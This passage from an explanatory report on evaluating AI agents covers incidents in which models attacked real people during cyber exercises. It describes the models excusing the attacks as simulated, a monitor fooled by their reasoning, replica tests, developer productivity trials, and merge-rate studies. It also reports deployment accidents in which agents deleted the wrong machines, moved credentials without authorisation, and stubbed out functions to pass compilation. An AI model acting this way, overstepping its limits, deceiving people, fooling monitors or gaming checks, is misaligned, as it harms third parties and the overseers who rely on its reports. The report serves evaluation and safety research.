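Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a blunt statement always stopped the upload. The two teams replayed different incidents, and Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool response, where reminders work best, while AISI's additions were part of a longer summary. AISI also followed the model for 50 turns, compared with five in Anthropic's restarts. Rates from restarts of different lengths are not comparable, because a model with a 2% chance of attacking on each turn would attack within five turns about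 10% of the time and within 50 turns about 64% of the time.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack even though they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Still, asking a model what it should do is a poor substitute for testing what it does, as the earlier experiment with a simulated bank also showed.

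The replays also show how the models came to claim that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 arguments that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. Another, circular argument was that the exercise must have a solution and every other way in was blocked, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

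All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The team calls this motivated reasoning. It hypothesizes, without having had access to the training data, that training had rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task.

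### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor an agent. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through an offline monitor, an AI judge that reviews completed runs. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the activity as therefore permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

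AI judges of GUI agents make a similar mistake when they accept an agent's account of what is on the screen. But hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor does not always help. The monitor caught the internal research model only because the model's reasoning described the harm. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing in the run. A monitor could check each run both with and without the reasoning and raise an alarm if the run looks harmful in either check, though this would cause more false alarms.

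Anthropic also tested a classifier from Claude Code, its coding product, that allows or blocks each action before the agent carries it out. The classifier would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the research model's incident, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic's newer monitors, built to stop agents from leaving their test environment, detected the behaviour reliably.

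### Newer models in simulated replicas

Both organisations built replicas of the incidents to test newer models from the beginning of a task. Anthropic's replica is a faulty capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet, and its only solution is out of bounds. A run counts as severely harmful if the model takes any of several actions, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. AISI's replica has 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at the challenge have failed. Its main measure is the share of runs in which the model tries to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

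| Model | Anthropic's replica: severely harmful action | AISI's replica: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Both replicas show a large improvement after Mythos 5, but they differ so much on its size that Opus 5 looks worrying in one and nearly harmless in the other. This may be mainly because AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack, while Anthropic's includes earlier steps such as a false identity. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on how much text the model can process.

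A low attempt rate isn't always a sign of restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in AISI's scenarios, but its reasoning for holding back was mainly about practical obstacles, whereas the reasoning of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was mostly about the harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might overcome the obstacles and attack.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model carried out more unauthorised attack activity than its OpenAI predecessors. In a later comparison, it attempted delivery in 32% of runs, against 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

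Similar behaviour appeared outside cybersecurity. Anthropic gave models tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system operations that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 70%, so this form of recklessness predates Mythos 5.

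### Better training or more suspicion?

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models do better. Anthropic attributes most of the improvement to training, while AISI thinks the models may have become better at recognising when their conduct is being tested.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 additional training tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. In 12 simulated scenarios, this model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

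AISI's doubts come from the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model might do harm in 80% of the runs in which it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects an alignment test. By the previous section's formula, if the share of runs in which it suspects a test then rose from zero to 62.5%, the measured rate of harm would fall from 80% to 30%.

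A second kind of awareness has the opposite effect. If a model thinks its targets are simulated but doesn't think its conduct is being tested, it may be more likely to attack them, which makes the measured rate too high. Both kinds of awareness can occur in the same run.

Anthropic's experiment is the stronger evidence because it changed the training directly. But it measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, not attacks on real systems, and the extra training may also have made the model more suspicious of tests. Training probably explains part of the improvement, but nobody has measured how much. Researchers could test this by suppressing the suspicion in both versions of the model and comparing them again.

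### What earlier tests had left out

Anthropic had not seen signs of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release tests. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise in which there were conflicting signs about whether the environment was real and the task had no permitted solution.

The online shop shows why the combination matters. Suppose a tester tells a GUI agent that it is working in a practice copy of the shop and asks it to correct order 1042. The copy doesn't contain that order, but the browser still has a login for the live shop, which does. The agent should report that the order is missing. If the copy were complete, the agent would have no reason to look elsewhere, and if the copy were sealed off, the agent couldn't reach the live shop. In either case, the test wouldn't reveal an agent that would log in to the live shop and reason that this is part of the exercise.

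A test like this must count giving up as a correct result, as OSWorld does for its infeasible tasks, and give the agent a working way to do so. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task within four turns every time when restarted from the point where its target disappeared. It did so within ten turns in only 40% of cases when restarted from the point where it was already debating whether the internet was real.

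Anthropic has made its faulty exercise a standard part of testing before release. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming most of them, it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

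Even a good replica is limited because Mythos 5 is right when it says its surroundings there are simulated, whereas it was wrong when it said so on the real internet during the incidents. Every severely harmful run in Anthropic's replica included some claim of this kind. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated everything as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but claimed the people were bots or actors. It made the same excuse about real people and companies in the incidents, so the replica results don't show that it would spare anyone it met in reality.

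Test runs restarted from an actual incident are more realistic because the evidence before the restart point came from real systems, but the responses after that point are still simulated.

### Harmful acts that a model excuses as simulated

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a harmful act as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says that nothing is real. In the incidents, models made this claim falsely and often supported it with invalid arguments. They also make it in everyday work. OpenAI has reported that 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic showed a model treating its situation as a simulation.

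Anthropic considers a model's behaviour less worrying when the model has good reason to conclude that it is in a replica, for instance because messages from supposed humans read like the output of a language model. But Anthropic still objects to the model concluding that anything is therefore allowed, because models can't reliably tell whether their surroundings are real.

An evaluator can account for both points by separately recording whether the model did harm, whether it excused the harm as simulated, and whether the evidence it had seen supported that excuse. A harmful run is more alarming when the excuse was poorly supported than when the simulation was obvious, but it should not count as safe in either case.

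Even if these runs count as failures, the replica's 82% isn't an estimate for real use. The model that ran Anthropic's simulation was trying to provoke harm, and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in practice.

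## Evidence from agents in everyday use

In everyday use, people decide which tasks to give an agent, step in when it goes wrong, and may not discover a mistake until weeks later. Benchmarks leave this out, because the benchmark's designers choose the tasks, the agent works alone, and its result counts as soon as the checker accepts it. Studies of real use can capture how people choose tasks, when they intervene, and which mistakes surface later, but researchers lose much of their control over the conditions.

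### Two trials with developers

A randomised trial keeps some of that control. In METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

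The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Users' impressions are therefore weak evidence of how much an agent helps. METR still runs surveys because they are cheap, but considers the most severe problem with them to be that people have difficulty with complex quantitative questions.

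A success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent saves time either. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and prompting an agent and checking its work takes 30. If the agent succeeds 38% of the time and the developer does the task by hand after each failure, the average time per task is 30 + 0.62 × 60, or about 67 minutes. At these task times, the agent saves time only if it succeeds on more than half of the tasks.

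METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these estimates from more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

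Both newer intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by then, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

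This selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two that take two hours with AI and 20 without. Together, the ten tasks take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving. The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

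Working time has also become harder to measure, because developers often do something else while an agent works. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) now calls the method unreliable. METR is considering alternatives, including giving every developer the same task. That would stop developers from withholding tasks but make the trial more like a benchmark.

### Merge rates on GitHub

Public project records cover far more work than a trial can. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests by coding agents, identified from bot accounts, labels and other traces. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that they come from 116,211 code repositories.

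The simplest score is the merge rate. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi et al., 2026) started from 11,048 closed pull requests in popular projects, of which maintainers had merged 6,774 (61%). *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah et al., 2026) looked only at bug fixes by four agents and found that 46.41% had been rejected.

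Rejections often have little to do with code quality. Peralta and colleagues attributed only 35.7% of rejections to clear failures by the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejections came from abandoned reviews, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. A duplicate can be good code submitted after someone else had solved the problem.

A merge is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. The maintainers in METR's blind review of benchmark patches examined every patch, but a merge on GitHub may only mean that the owner trusted the agent.

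Merge rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. Suppose maintainers merge 90% of agent A's changes on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, while agent B's rates are 95% and 50%. Agent B is better at both. But if users give A 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and give B the reverse, A's overall merge rate will be 80% and B's will be 59%.

Comparing pull requests from the same people and projects removes some of these differences. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites one such study, in which maintainers merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than human-written ones. Even then, developers may give the agent different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

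### Fixes after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether merged changes later needed repair. They followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents and 5,044 by people, in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they don't cover current models.

For each merge, the team looked for a later pull request that was labelled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files (excluding boilerplate such as changelogs), and was merged within 30 days. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the later change repaired the earlier one. A person rechecked samples of its verdicts and found that 90% of the fixes it had accepted were genuine.

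Of the 4,505 agent merges that the team could follow for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a possible fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. Counting every later fix to the same file would have overstated the rate about fivefold.

To compare agents with people, the team used merges from the same period:

| | Merges followed for 30 days | With a verified fix |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,012 | 74 (3.68%) |
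| People | 4,063 | 95 (2.34%) |

Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is good evidence of a difference, but the difference is small, at about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merges before adjusting for the project. Half the fixes arrived within a week.

More fixes don't necessarily mean more defects. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merges, and developers may ask an agent to repair small flaws they would otherwise tolerate. The comparison also doesn't adjust for task difficulty. The method can undercount defects too, because it misses defects that nobody noticed, repairs in other files, and reverts that the dataset doesn't label as fixes.

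The rates are too uncertain to rank the agents. Claude Code had the lowest at 3.2%, but that is two merges out of 63. OpenAI Codex had the highest at 5.5% of 2,049.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite other studies that measure different kinds of rework. In one, agents' code was later changed less often than human code, but the changes were more often corrections. In another, 22.7% of the problems that automatic code analysis found in agents' contributions were still in the latest version of the project. A low rate of later fixes can therefore mean either that the code is sound or that nobody has fixed its problems.

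Within a project, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) in a pull request gave some warning at the time of the merge that it would need a fix. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another of similar size had 6.1 times the odds of needing one. Across all projects, however, the number of commits hardly differed between merges that needed a fix and those that didn't.

### Tests built from real conversations

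AI companies can build tests from records of use that outsiders can't see. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a sample of real conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders count several kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast how often each will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same graders check real conversations with it to measure how accurate the forecast was.

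The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The team measures the error of a forecast as a factor:

error = the larger of (predicted rate / actual rate) and (actual rate / predicted rate)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of behavior rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. For an actual rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was by a factor of 21. The team predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

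The simulation's forecasts were better than those from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. However, simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was more accurate for nine of 20 behaviours, and the simulation had no overall advantage over this assumption.

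The simulation's predictions were more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but less accurate for six of the nine that changed less. OpenAI's announcement reports only the simulation's advantage on the behaviours that changed most. Those are the important ones to predict, but nobody knows which they are until after the release.

Models can recognize artificial tests, a problem that using real conversations largely solves. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 100% of SWE-bench runs.

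Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues simulated coding sessions using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex. Another model imitated the tools, with access to a copy of the original code and examples of earlier tool responses. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the model imitating the tools did not have the code and examples, the simulated run was chosen 11.6% of the time.

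In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that such a simulation predicted GPT-5.6 Sol would show more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5, for example deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of staff use showed an increase of similar size. This supports the method, but some of the simulated conversations came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction wasn't based only on use of the older model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) predicted about 53% fewer serious flags than for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on more than 54,000 internal tasks.

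OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The ChatGPT simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would correct the model or what would go wrong later.

Outsiders generally can't get the private conversations needed to repeat these tests, so Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, instead. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still accurate enough for a rough check.

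### Accidents in ordinary use

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also describes an accident during its staff's ordinary work. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the card. When the agent couldn't find them where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 may have been lost, and stopped after the user objected.

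A benchmark that checked only whether machines 1, 2 and 3 were gone would not have recorded this damage. It might have failed the run because those machines still existed elsewhere, or passed it because they were missing from the place it checked. To detect the damage, the designers would have needed to include other machines with work in progress and compare them before and after the run.

Some tests do count destructive actions. In OpenAI's tests with simulated workplace programs, GPT-5.6 Sol had a destructive-action rate of 2.9%, which fell to 0.0% with a policy on when to ask for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% with and without the policy. But these tests cover work in browsers and office programs, so they are weak evidence about an agent that manages remote machines.

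Agents working on the same code can also interfere with one another. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using many copies of Claude to translate Bun, a widely used set of JavaScript tools, into Rust. About two minutes into the main run, one agent temporarily stored uncommitted changes, another retrieved stored changes, and then an agent ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. Sumner banned these commands and restarted the process.

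SWE-bench could not have recorded this accident, because each agent works alone and the grader applies its patch to a fresh copy of the code. A test for such accidents would need to run several agents in one shared copy and check whether each agent's work was still there at the end.

In another case from the GPT-5.6 system card, a remote job couldn't read its cloud files. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied some to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to move credentials. Checking only whether the job was running again would not detect the violation.

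### Why accident reports give no rate

Such cases show what can happen, but not how often. The number of published reports depends on three quantities:

reports = number of runs × harm rate × share of harmful runs that somebody notices and reports

Suppose people report 20 accidents in a year. If there were ten million runs and people reported 1% of accidents, the harm rate is one in 5,000 runs. If there were 100 million runs and people reported half of all accidents, it is one in 2.5 million. The same 20 reports are compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 500.

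The number of reports can also rise because more people use agents, even if each run becomes safer. Journalists and users are more likely to report a deleted database than a lost draft, so published cases probably overstate the share of accidents that are severe.

A company that monitors all its own agents' runs knows how many there were, so it can estimate how often the agents misbehave. OpenAI describes the absolute rates of misbehaviour among its staff's coding agents as low, but its monitor can miss cases, and OpenAI cautions that its staff use the agents differently from outside customers.

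### The port of Bun to Rust

Despite the early mishap, the translation of Bun succeeded. It turned 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and the port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he had an interest in presenting the project as a success. A single case also can't establish how often agents succeed or cause harm, and developers may be less likely to write about ports that fail.

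Before most of the code existed, Sumner and Claude wrote a guide for translating common patterns and tested it on three of the 1,448 files. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They found, for example, code that would have released the same memory twice.

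Sumner also watched how the agents worked. When he asked them to make the program compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He changed the reviewers' instructions so they would reject such code, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks on some systems. Sumner merged the port only after all the tests passed on six platforms, and he confirmed that none had been skipped or deleted. The port then went through further security reviews and automated testing with unusual inputs.

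Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a necessary operation was inside a debugging check that Rust removes from release versions, so the program worked for its developers but broke for some users. In another, a temporary value lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit.

By July 2026, the new version of Bun also fixed 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig release. Claude Code had been running on it since June, and Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux but that hardly anyone otherwise noticed the change. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained the unreleased version of Bun.

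The port was unusually easy to check because the old program already defined what the new one had to do. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. If the tests had been written in Zig, the agents might have had to translate them too, which would have made them a less independent check.
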